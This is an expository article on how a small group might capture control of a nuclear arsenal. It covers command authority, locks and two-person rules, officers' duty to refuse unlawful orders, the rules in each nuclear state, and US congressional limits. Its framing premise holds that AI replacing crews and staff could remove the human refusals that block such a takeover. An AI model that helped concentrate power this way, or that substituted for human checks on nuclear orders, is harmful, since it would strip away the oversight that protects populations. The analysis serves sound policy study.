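# Control of nuclear arsenals by a small group: institutional capture, existing safeguards and the effect of advanced AI

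## What controlling a nuclear arsenal means

Control of a nuclear arsenal is the power to decide whether a state uses its nuclear weapons and to have that decision carried out. A state's national command authority is the person or body with the legal right to order their use. Its nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications used to make, check, send and carry out nuclear orders. Most safeguards in these systems protect against accidents, foreign attack and soldiers who act without orders. A few people could also gain control of the arsenal by taking over the offices that command it, even if all these safeguards worked as intended.

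Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, meaning that armed forces could use them. The rest were retired American, Russian and French warheads awaiting dismantlement.

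| State | First test | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | – | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | – | 60 | 60 |
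| Israel | unknown | – | 90 | 90 |

A dash means none or a negligible number. All of these figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, Britain and France have stopped publishing their stockpile sizes, and the last treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data expired in February 2026.

The number of deployed warheads matters as much for control as the total. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Before a stored warhead can be used, people have to prepare it, such as by installing components and loading it onto a launcher. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Anyone who took over Pakistan's government in peacetime would need storage and assembly crews to make its nuclear weapons ready for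 use.

### The claim and its premises

The claim at issue is that a small group could gain a nuclear arsenal by capturing the offices that command it, or the bodies that fill and check those offices, without seizing a single weapon. It has four premises:

- Few offices hold nuclear authority.
- A small group can capture those offices.
- The people below will comply with orders that come from them.
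- Advanced AI reduces how many such people are needed.

The premise about the number of offices is the easiest to check, at least for the United States. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (US Department of Defense, 2024) names the president as the sole authority for using the country's nuclear weapons. The history of coups is the best evidence on whether a group could capture such an office. Compliance is harder to judge in advance, because a group can formally hold an office without anyone acting on its orders.

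The claim can hold today even if the premise about AI is false. The premise affects how much the claim depends on the compliance of crews and staff officers. Replacing some of them with software changes little if they would obey whoever occupies the right office, but if many of them would refuse, it might remove the main obstacle to a group trying to take control of the arsenal.

### Authority, ability and custody

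"Control" covers at least three things, and a group can have one without the others. Legal authority is the right to order nuclear use. Practical ability is the power to have an order carried out, which requires working communications, the right codes and people who will act. Physical custody is possession of the weapons themselves. The Department of Defense defines custody as responsibility for the control, transfer and movement of weapons and for access to them.

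The authority to decide whether a nuclear weapon is used and the physical ability to use it can belong to different people. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, opens with what American visitors found at airfields in Germany and Turkey during the Cold War. An allied aircraft stood on the runway, loaded with fully operational American nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When one of the visitors, the weapons physicist Harold Agnew, heard the sentry say he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

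On that runway, the US president had the legal authority to use the weapon, the United States had custody of it through one teenager, and the German pilot had most of the practical ability to use it. The German command could have used the weapon without having any right to it, while the president would have needed a German pilot to carry out an order to use it.

The arrangement still exists in a much safer form. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 American bombs are at air bases in European NATO states. Allied aircraft would deliver some of them, but the US Air Force keeps custody of them all.

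Custody, authority and the ability to use the weapons can also be separate for a group that captures a government. If the group occupied a storage site, it would have custody of weapons it might be unable to use, and if it took the presidency, it would have authority, or a claim to authority, over weapons that other people still held. The claim under discussion is about taking the presidency. It rests on the assumptions that whoever has authority can also use the weapons, and that custody then hardly matters because the custodians are already following orders.

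### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must work every time the proper authority orders it to, and must never go off otherwise. The US Department of Defense reports in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, that insiders call this the "always/never rule". The "never" part includes numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance that it detonates prematurely must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident, such as a fire or an aircraft crash.

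Engineers can test a warhead against heat and lightning, but disobedience is harder to measure, and here the two halves of the rule conflict. If crews cannot fire without a signal from the capital, the "always" half fails when a surprise attack kills the leadership or cuts its communications. If crews can fire without that signal, nothing physical stops them from doing so in peacetime.

In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than other arms. They call the result a trilemma because measures that serve one aim tend to damage another.

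States settle the conflict in one of two broad ways. Under assertive control, leaders keep the ability to use the weapons and lower commanders cannot act alone, so the weapons cannot be used if the leaders are lost. Under delegative control, leaders give lower commanders the ability to use weapons so that the force still works when the leaders are cut off.

The United States delegated considerable authority to use nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In May 1957, President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use them in specified circumstances when there was no time for a presidential decision. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted to narrow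 this plan in 1968. The government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these powers in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any remain.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that the two labels mainly describe when a state hands over the ability to use its nuclear weapons. Every nuclear state does so at some point, whatever it does about the authority to use them. Britain hands it over in peacetime, since its missile submarines carry everything their crews need to launch. Pakistan and North Korea probably keep tight control until early in a crisis, then hand over the ability quickly. The political scientist Arceneaux considers such early delegation a danger to stability between states. Narang thought China would hand over the ability only deep into a war, perhaps after absorbing a nuclear strike.

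That picture of China may be going out of date. Kristensen and Korda think China now keeps around 34 warheads with operational forces and India has occasionally put about a dozen on a submarine. They stress that both figures are uncertain.

Narang's point about timing also applies to capture, because the number of people whose consent a captor needs can change. It may be large in peacetime, when warheads and launchers are in different places under different custodians, and much smaller a week into a crisis. South Africa, which built six weapons and later gave them up, kept them disassembled, and assembling one required political, military and scientific representatives. A group that had captured only the presidency would still have needed the military and scientific representatives.

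### Locks, pairs and the pull toward the top

The permissive action link is one of the two main safeguards against rogue subordinates. It is a lock, in or attached to a weapon, that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a code held by higher authority. Narang notes that such links can only delay unauthorised use and were never meant to make it impossible.

The locks were a response to conditions on runways like the one Agnew visited. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped dispersing weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install the locks. American officials feared "an Ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy ordered the locks deployed in June 1962.

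The two-person rule requires that nobody handles or launches a nuclear weapon alone. In the United States, at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with access to its most sensitive information about the weapons' vulnerabilities from serving on such a team, which separates that knowledge from physical access to the weapons.

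According to the Department of Defense's handbook, American missile, submarine and bomber crews also need a code from outside the crew before they can launch or release their weapons.

Each of these measures shifts freedom of action from the people closest to the weapon to whoever can release the codes or issue an order that crews will accept as genuine. A state can leave its arsenal usable from many places only if it trusts its colonels. Otherwise, it must centralize control above them, and the more thoroughly it does so, the more an intruder gains by seizing the center.

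The safeguards offer little help against such an intruder, because their designers meant to stop other people. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied permissive action links, lists the parties they guard against: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or come under pressure, and allies. The leader cannot be on the list, because the codes exist to carry out the leader's decisions. A code can show that an order came through the proper channel, but not that the person who gave it holds office lawfully. The Department of Defense's definition of deliberate unauthorised use has a similar gap. It covers a detonation "not authorized by the President", but does not settle whether an order from someone who had gained or kept the presidency unlawfully would count as authorised.

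In the United States, the two-person rule covers the handling and launching of nuclear weapons, but not the decision to use them, which belongs to the president alone. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, an essay from the Washington research centre CSIS, treats presidential authority as the American solution to the problem of civilian control. This solution works only as long as the president remains accountable to the constitution.

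A group that controls the top of an assertive system can reliably stop anyone else from using the arsenal, because locks can keep crews from firing against the leader's wishes. Its own power to use the arsenal is much less reliable, however, because a lock cannot make a crew fire.

Spreading control out would not remove the risk either. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with delegated authority is necessarily able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down. When seven commanders had such authority, there were seven more offices worth capturing, although a group that held only the capital would not have had a monopoly on control of the arsenal.

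### Capture and coups

Capture means gaining effective control of an institution, lawfully or not, while it keeps its formal authority. A captured office stays in the chain of command and issues orders in the usual form. A military coup is an illegal seizure of government by people who command armed forces. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on his or her own power. Capture is a broader idea and can happen without either kind of coup, for instance when a leader lawfully appoints personal followers to every relevant post.

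Officers who seize a government have troops, and may have custody of some weapons, but they lack legal authority and must persuade the nuclear forces to accept them as the new command. A leader who carries out an executive coup already has that authority, along with the codes and communications needed to use it. The leader needs the nuclear forces to keep operating as before and potential objectors to stay quiet. Where one person has sole authority, meaning the power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent, an executive coup is the more direct way to gain control of an arsenal.

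### Whose cooperation counts

All this depends on four groups of people, which can overlap. The smallest group makes the decisions and consists of the national command authority, anyone who lawfully replaces it, and any commander to whom it has delegated its power.

Far more people pass on orders. They include the aides and staff officers who turn a decision into a formal order, and the communications personnel who authenticate and transmit it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, lists five functions of American nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to act. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems that support these functions.

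Information also travels up these channels, so the people who run them influence what the leader believes as well as what the crews hear. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Korda warns that some nuclear-armed states are drifting toward authoritarianism and that their leaders may no longer receive accurate data in a crisis. Someone who seized the leader's office and surrounded it with loyalists would run the same risk.

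Missile, submarine and bomber crews carry out the orders. Where warheads are kept in storage, so do the custodians who release them and the technicians who prepare them. Locks, screening and the two-person rule constrain these people more heavily than anyone else. They are trained to act on a valid order, and the compliance premise depends largely on that training working.

The remaining group is the people who could intervene but do not. Legislators can remove a leader, judges can rule an appointment unlawful, and ministers or generals outside the nuclear chain can refuse to recognise a new government. Police and troops near the capital can physically stop a takeover. A captor only needs these people to hesitate, or to wait for someone else to move first, until the new command has established itself. The sentry on the runway was in this position, because the aircraft could have left without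 his help as long as he did not shoot.

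## Who can order nuclear use, by law and procedure

In the United States, only the president can lawfully order the use of nuclear weapons. The order goes to a command centre, normally in the Pentagon, and from there to crews in bunkers, submarines and aircraft. No weapon is launched unless at least some of those crews carry out the order. The United States has published more about this procedure than any other nuclear state, so it is easiest to see there who could refuse.

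### The origin of sole authority

The US president's sole authority to order nuclear use began as a practice. In July 1945 the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to drop the first atomic bomb on Japan. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that President Truman did not start the process that produced it. She thinks his exclusion from much of the planning was probably a major reason why he took control of the weapons that August. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to the president. Later governments reaffirmed the rule and usually justify it by the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, but that "history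 had given him this power."

In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an overview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher writes that Truman introduced sole authority to limit his generals. Like the locks and the two-person rule, sole authority restrains the people below the president.

### From the president to the crews

Much of the planning for nuclear use happens long before any order. The president issues guidance on what the nuclear forces should achieve. The secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, turn it into more detailed instructions. Planners at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, then choose targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers take part throughout. The finished options go into a "black book" inside the briefcase known as the football, which a military aide carries wherever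 the president goes. Military lawyers have therefore already approved any of these options that a president picks, but without knowing the circumstances in which it would be used.

At a 2017 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, printed as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the political scientist Peter Feaver described two ways an order can begin. The military may alert the president that satellites and radars have detected what looks like an attack, or the president may start the process. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. If the president starts the process, there is usually no such deadline, and everyone involved has time to ask questions.

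The next step is a conference call. In most situations, increasingly senior people join, and the secretary of defence or the chairman asks the president to join. In a massive surprise attack, officers would probably bring in the president immediately. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's main command post, convenes a formal decision conference, where the commander of Strategic Command would probably present the options.

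The US president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, lists the advisers whose recommendations the president will consider, but it requires only the president's authorisation. Some advisers might be impossible to reach in an emergency, and the president can ignore the others or not ask them.

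General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command". If the president ordered a launch, he said, he would join the conference to help authenticate the order and make sure that the president understood its implications.

The secretary of defence's role is less certain. Brian McKeon, a former acting head of the Pentagon's policy office, testified in 2017 that the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the commander of Strategic Command. In the procedure that Knight-Boyle describes, however, the president gives the order directly to the command centre and doesn't need the secretary's approval, so the president can apparently bypass the secretary in practice, despite the legal chain of command.

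A president who dislikes the prepared options can ask for a new one. Planners can plan a small strike fairly quickly, but a large one with new objectives would take too long in a crisis. Lawyers and planners at Strategic Command, the Joint Staff and the secretary's office review the new plan before the president can order it. An unusual order therefore involves more people than a standard one, and more of them have a reason to object.

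The president then has to prove his or her identity with a code on a card known as the biscuit, which some presidents carry themselves and others leave in the football. Officers at the command centre use the code to confirm that they are speaking to the president. It does not unlock any weapons, although people often call it "the nuclear codes".

Authentication establishes who gave the order, not whether it is wise or legal. A president who was drunk, misled by a false alarm, or intent on destroying a city for no military purpose would pass the check as easily as one who had thought carefully.

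Once officers have confirmed the president's identity, the command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message. The message, reportedly about 150 characters long, contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes the crews need. The centre could send it within a minute of the president's order. The crews compare its authentication codes with their own sealed codes. If the codes match, the crews know the message is genuine, but they do not learn why the president gave the order or whether anyone objected.

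The number of people who must cooperate to carry out a launch order depends on the weapon. Launching a submarine's missiles reportedly takes four people, including the captain. On land, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them, even if the other six officers refuse. The missiles could take off within about two minutes of the crews receiving the order, and nobody can recall them after launch.

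### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, disobeying a lawful order can be punished by five years' confinement in peacetime and by death in wartime.

The 2017 hearing was the first in Congress on nuclear launch authority since 1976, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told senators that the military does not follow orders blindly. He said an order must come from someone with the authority to command and must comply with the law of armed conflict. The main legal requirements are military necessity, distinction between military targets and civilians, and proportionality between the harm to civilians and the military gain.

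Senator Ben Cardin asked whether Kehler could have disobeyed the president if he thought a nuclear first strike failed the test of proportionality, and Kehler said yes. Another senator asked what he would have done if an order had arrived without the usual consultation. Kehler said he would have replied that he had a question and was "not ready to proceed". When the senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

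McKeon said the president would probably first tell the secretary of defence to order the commander to comply. If the commander still refused, the president could replace the commander or the secretary, though McKeon said this would be "a real constitutional crisis". A commander's refusal might therefore only delay a strike until someone more willing took over. The Senate has to confirm a new commander of Strategic Command, but a deputy could presumably act in the meantime.

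The commander's judgement matters so much because the people further down have almost no information on which to base their own. Kehler spent much of his early career in missile launch centres, where he had no way of knowing whether a target was lawful and relied on his superiors to ensure it was. McKeon told the committee that the system is meant to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant from making this decision. Knight-Boyle concludes that preventing an unlawful strike depends on the senior officers at the command centre and the commander of Strategic Command, who can see the warning data and would know whether the United States was under attack.

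Even these officers would have no clear standard for deciding whether to refuse an order. Senator Todd Young asked how convinced someone must be that an order is disproportionate before refusing it, and neither McKeon nor Kehler could name a legal test. Feaver said officers presume an order is legal if it comes from the proper authority through the chain of command. Senator Marco Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" who might disobey any order they disagreed with.

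The law also permits very destructive strikes. Greg Weaver, a former deputy director of strategic plans on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he would consider a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans proportionate, provided that the president's advisers could show it would have that effect. Weaver was not very worried about a president ordering a nuclear attack out of nowhere. He saw much less protection against "the president being erratic in a war", when commanders already expect orders to use force and can more easily find a legal argument for them.

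The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine senior officers simply answering "You got it, boss" to an illegal order, though he conceded it was theoretically possible. Blair (2020), a former missile launch officer, was more pessimistic. In *Loose Cannons*, he described the president's authority as "unfettered" and wanted to reorganise the chain of command.

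Kehler's confidence deserves some weight because he knows the officers and the procedure, but he was predicting how people would behave in a situation that has never occurred. Defence secretary James Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021 were worried enough to ask officers to consult them before acting on a nuclear order, though the officers had no legal duty to do so.

Neither of Kehler's two tests is designed to detect a captured presidency. The first is whether the person giving the order has command authority, which a president who has disabled Congress or the courts might still appear to have. The second is whether the strike itself is lawful, and officers could find that it is under the law of armed conflict if such a president ordered an attack on a military target during a real crisis. To refuse the order, they would have to decide for themselves that the person giving it was no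 longer the lawful president, and the published launch procedure gives them no way to do that.

### The dispute over reminding troops of the duty

Since November 2025, even stating the duty to refuse illegal orders has been politically dangerous in the United States. That month, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds, including Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, released a video telling service members that they could refuse such orders. President Trump called the remarks seditious and wrote that the lawmakers should be arrested and tried, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight*.

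In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Kelly a letter of censure threatening criminal prosecution, and began a review that could reduce Kelly's retirement rank and pay. Kelly sued him a week later. On 11 February Kelly spoke to reporters about a failed attempt to have a grand jury indict him (News From The States, 2026). The next day a federal judge temporarily blocked the punishment (Michigan Public, 2026), and the government appealed. At the appeal hearing in May, the judges disagreed over whether Kelly had ever told troops to disobey lawful orders, and a split decision seemed likely, according to Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026).

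According to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, the government argued that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions supported Hegseth's inference that he was encouraging troops to disobey lawful orders. The government did not dispute that troops may refuse unlawful ones.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders has not changed, but officers now know that the defence secretary tried to punish Senator Kelly for describing it. A serving officer who wrongly judged an order to be unlawful would have far more to lose than Kelly did. This may make officers more hesitant to refuse orders, although there is no public evidence of how it has affected the nuclear forces.

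### France and the United Kingdom

France's system resembles the American one closely enough that critics in the 1970s called it a "nuclear monarchy", a nickname its leaders later adopted. In *France*, a study of the country's nuclear command, Pelopidas (2019) traces the president's authority to the constitution and two decrees. The first decree, in 1964, covered the strategic air forces, which carried all of France's nuclear weapons at the time. People generally took it to cover later weapons as well, but the government made this explicit only in the second decree, in 1996.

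Three people take part in a French nuclear order: the president, the chief of the defence staff, who has to make sure that the forces carry it out, and the president's private chief of staff, who heads a small military staff at the Élysée Palace. Former presidents and private chiefs of staff have testified that the president has half of the necessary code and the private chief of staff has the other half. If they are right, France has a kind of two-person rule at the top, which the United States lacks. However, the private chief of staff works for the president, who could probably find a more cooperative officer if the current one objected.

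Aircraft crews would also need the cooperation of a branch of the gendarmerie, a military police force, which guards the warheads under the defence minister's authority. This branch releases the warheads when the nuclear operations centre authorises it.

The president's staff may also have more influence than the law suggests. In his memoirs, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing recalled preparing for an exercise that simulated a Soviet invasion. The chief of the defence staff described the point at which the president would give the nuclear order. Giscard corrected him, pointing out that the president would first have to decide whether to give it.

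If the French president is incapacitated, nuclear authority passes to the prime minister and then to the defence minister. The rest of the list is secret, but several accounts place a civilian chosen by the president next. The president of the Senate, who comes first in the succession for other war powers, said after a 2016 documentary that he had not known about this arrangement. Someone outside the government could therefore inherit a claim to the arsenal without the public or the president of the Senate knowing about the appointment.

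Pelopidas is cautious about nearly all of this evidence. It comes mostly from officials whose duty is to make the system look reliable, and a 2008 law allows the government to keep nuclear documents classified forever. Even the contents of the president's nuclear briefcase are uncertain. An officer who had carried it described it as mostly symbolic. A former private chief of staff said it contained a coding machine, but admitted three years later that he had never looked inside.

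In the United Kingdom, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. This power comes from the royal prerogative rather than an act of Parliament. The prerogative is a set of powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name. The prime minister chooses deputies to make the decision if he or she is killed or cannot be reached, and writes a sealed letter to the commander of each missile submarine with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

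The prime minister's decision still has to go through the armed forces. A former chief of the defence staff told the BBC in 2008 that if a prime minister had gone mad, the chief would make sure nobody obeyed the order. Like Kehler, he was describing what he expected a senior officer to do. British law does not give the chief a formal veto.

### Russia's three briefcases

Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, last revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. But three people have briefcases that connect them to the nuclear command network: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the organisation that directs the armed forces. The briefcases, known as Cheget, allow their holders to receive warnings, consult each other and give permission for a launch. The permission goes to the General Staff, which sends the launch order to the forces.

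Russia has not published a rule on whether the president's permission is enough. In some accounts, the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff must also approve. In others, the extra briefcases are for consultation and serve as backups in case the president is killed. Senator Jeff Merkley told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2017 that President Boris Yeltsin had activated his briefcase after Norway launched a research rocket. Yeltsin did not order a strike, so the incident does not show whose approval he would have needed.

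Some Western analysts have also concluded that the General Staff could technically launch missiles without the president's permission. If this is still true, a group might be able to use Russia's arsenal without capturing the presidency, if it had the senior officers who turn the president's permission into orders. Those officers would have no legal authority to issue such orders alone.

### China's shrinking commission

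China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, whose chairman is Xi Jinping. Under the "chairman responsibility system", the chairman has overall responsibility for the commission's work. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), this gives the chairman alone the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That is probably right, but China has not published a procedure for nuclear use. The chairman might be expected to consult the rest of the commission or the Politburo Standing Committee, the highest body of the Communist Party, and outsiders do not know what would happen if they disagreed with him.

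Xi also leads the party and is China's president, but the relevant office here is the chairmanship of the commission. Different people have sometimes held these posts. Deng Xiaoping chaired the commission for most of the 1980s without being the party's general secretary. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 but remained chairman of the commission for almost two more years.

The current commission had seven members when it took office in October 2022. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his seat in 2023. Miao Hua, who ran the military's political department, and He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen, lost theirs in 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and into Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the military's chief anti-corruption official, as the only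 original members who had not been removed or placed under investigation.

There is no evidence that any of these men could have vetoed a nuclear order, so their removal may not have changed the formal procedure, but it did remove most of the officers senior enough to question the chairman in person. Xi has also replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The new leaders know what happened to their predecessors, which might make them less willing to object. But they have had less time to build personal loyalty among their subordinates, so a new chairman could not be certain that an order passed through them would be carried out.

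### Committees in India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have assigned the decision to committees. In January 2003 the Indian government announced that its Nuclear Command Authority consisted of two councils. Only the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, provides advice and carries out the Political Council's decisions. The government did not explain how the Political Council votes or whether the prime minister could act without it. It also approved alternative chains of command for retaliation but did not describe them.

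The prime minister chairs Pakistan's National Command Authority, whose members include both ministers and senior military officers. Pakistani officials have said that the members try to reach consensus and take a majority vote if they cannot. The military-run Strategic Plans Division manages the arsenal from day to day. A prime minister would therefore need the officers' cooperation to use the weapons, but it is less certain that the officers would need the prime minister's. The 27th Amendment to Pakistan's constitution, passed in November 2025, further increased the army's influence over the arsenal.

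North Korea has no comparable committee. Its 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un, as president of state affairs, complete power over nuclear decisions.

### How many offices a group would have to capture

The table compares the formal rules. "Consent" means agreement that the rules require before an order is valid. Every state also needs the cooperation of the people who transmit the order and launch the weapons, but "consent" does not include it.

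| State | Formal decider | Anyone else whose consent is required | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody | Strong: official documents and testimony from former officials |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Nobody | Fairly strong on authority, weaker on procedure |
| France | President | Possibly the private chief of staff, who reportedly has half the code | Strong on the law, weak on practice |
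| Russia | President | Possibly the defence minister or chief of the General Staff | Strong on the formal decider, conflicting on consent |
| China | Probably the chairman of the Central Military Commission | Unknown | Weak: no published procedure for nuclear use |
| India | Political Council, chaired by the prime minister | Possibly other council members | Strong on the institution, weak on how it decides |
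| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Probably other members, including officers | Fairly strong on the institution, weak on how it decides |
| North Korea | President of state affairs | Nobody | Strong on the law, very weak on practice |
| Israel | Not published | Unknown | Very weak: Israel does not acknowledge its arsenal |

A group would need to capture only one office to gain the legal authority to use nuclear weapons in the United States, the United Kingdom or North Korea, and probably also in China. In France, it would need to capture the presidency and perhaps also the post of private chief of staff, though the president could probably replace the person in that post.

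Pakistan is the clearest case in which a group would need to capture several offices, because its committee includes officers with their own power over the arsenal. India also requires several on paper, but its prime minister chooses the other ministers, so someone who had captured that office could fill the Political Council with supporters if it consists mainly of ministers. The published evidence does not settle whether a group would need one office or two in Russia, or whether the General Staff could act without the president. There is too little information to say how many offices a group would need in Israel.

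## How legislatures and constitutions limit or transfer nuclear authority

Legislatures rarely have a say in whether to use nuclear weapons, but they can affect who decides and how long that person stays in office. The US Congress can remove a president. Pakistan's parliament has rewritten the rules on who commands the country's nuclear forces, and North Korea's assembly no longer has the legal power to remove Kim Jong Un. A group that wanted control of an arsenal might need a legislature to protect a leader who already had nuclear authority, or to transfer that authority to someone else.

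### Limits on a US president

According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), the president's sole authority rests on laws passed by Congress as well as on the role of commander-in-chief. One of these laws lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons to the Department of Defense for whatever use the president thinks national defence requires. Congress could amend these laws, and both Congress and the courts have several other ways to restrain a president. The numbers in the table assume that every member votes.

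| Lever | People needed | Time | Could it stop an order already given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Enough voters to win 270 of 538 electors | Up to four years | No |
| Impeachment and conviction | 218 representatives and 67 senators | Weeks or months | No |
| 25th Amendment | Vice-president and 8 of 15 department heads | Possibly hours | Only if they acted before the launch |
| New law, including one on declaring war | Majorities in both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Weeks or months | No |
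| Appropriations | A majority in either chamber, to refuse new money | Months | No |
| Senate confirmation | A majority of senators | Weeks or months | No |
| Courts | One judge at first, probably five Supreme Court justices in the end | Days to years | Almost certainly not |

An election can remove a president's authority over the nuclear arsenal without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. The president's term ends at noon on 20 January, and authority passes to the successor then, whether or not the outgoing president agrees. A president who loses an election keeps that authority for about eleven weeks, until the term ends.

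If a US president dies, resigns or is removed from office, the vice-president takes over. Next in line are the speaker of the House, the senior senator who serves as president pro tempore, and the cabinet. Congress therefore chooses two of the first three people in the line. It must also approve the president's nominee for a vacant vice-presidency. Gerald Ford became vice-president this way in 1973 and president the next year, so he gained sole authority over the American arsenal without winning a national election.

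An impeached president keeps every power, including nuclear authority, until the Senate convicts. The House has impeached a president four times, and the Senate has never convicted one. In January 2021 the House impeached President Trump two days after members introduced the charge, but the Senate did not vote until a month later, after he had left office.

The 25th Amendment is much faster. The vice-president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments can declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job, and the vice-president immediately becomes acting president. If the president disputes the declaration, the vice-president and department heads have four days to repeat it. Congress then has 21 days to decide, and needs two-thirds of both chambers to keep the president out of power. Nobody has used this procedure against a president.

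Nine people could therefore take nuclear authority away from a president within hours, but the president chose all nine and can dismiss any of them except the vice-president. Congress could make the procedure less dependent on the president's appointees by passing a law that gives the cabinet's role to another body, but it has never done so.

Congress last declared war in 1942. Presidents have fought several wars since then without a declaration, and it remains unsettled whether a nuclear first strike would need one. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president, in most cases, to end the use of forces in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves it. The president must also notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, but a nuclear strike could be over before the notification was due.

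Congress could try to write a clearer rule. In 2017, some members proposed requiring a declaration of war before any nuclear first use (DiPippa, *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*). The president could veto such a bill and, if Congress overrode the veto, might claim the law was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), Congress could probably end nuclear weapons production by refusing to fund it. Restricting the president's control of weapons the armed forces already have would raise much harder questions about war powers, which the future chief justice William Rehnquist once called "the most difficult area of all of the Constitution".

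Withholding money is also a slow way to limit an existing arsenal. During the government shutdown in October 2025, the agency that builds and maintains American warheads sent about 1,400 employees home, but missile crews stayed on duty.

Courts are even less likely to intervene in time. A plaintiff would have to know about the order and persuade a judge to hear the case within minutes. Even when there is more time, judges often dismiss disputes between Congress and the president over war powers without deciding them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* (2017).

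The threat of prosecution afterwards is weak too. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have absolute immunity for exercising their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. The officers who carry out an order do not share this immunity, but a president can pardon them for federal crimes.

### What a president gains by capturing Congress

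A president who captured Congress would mainly gain protection from removal and from new limits on nuclear authority. This would not add any power to launch nuclear weapons, because the president can already order a launch without Congress's consent.

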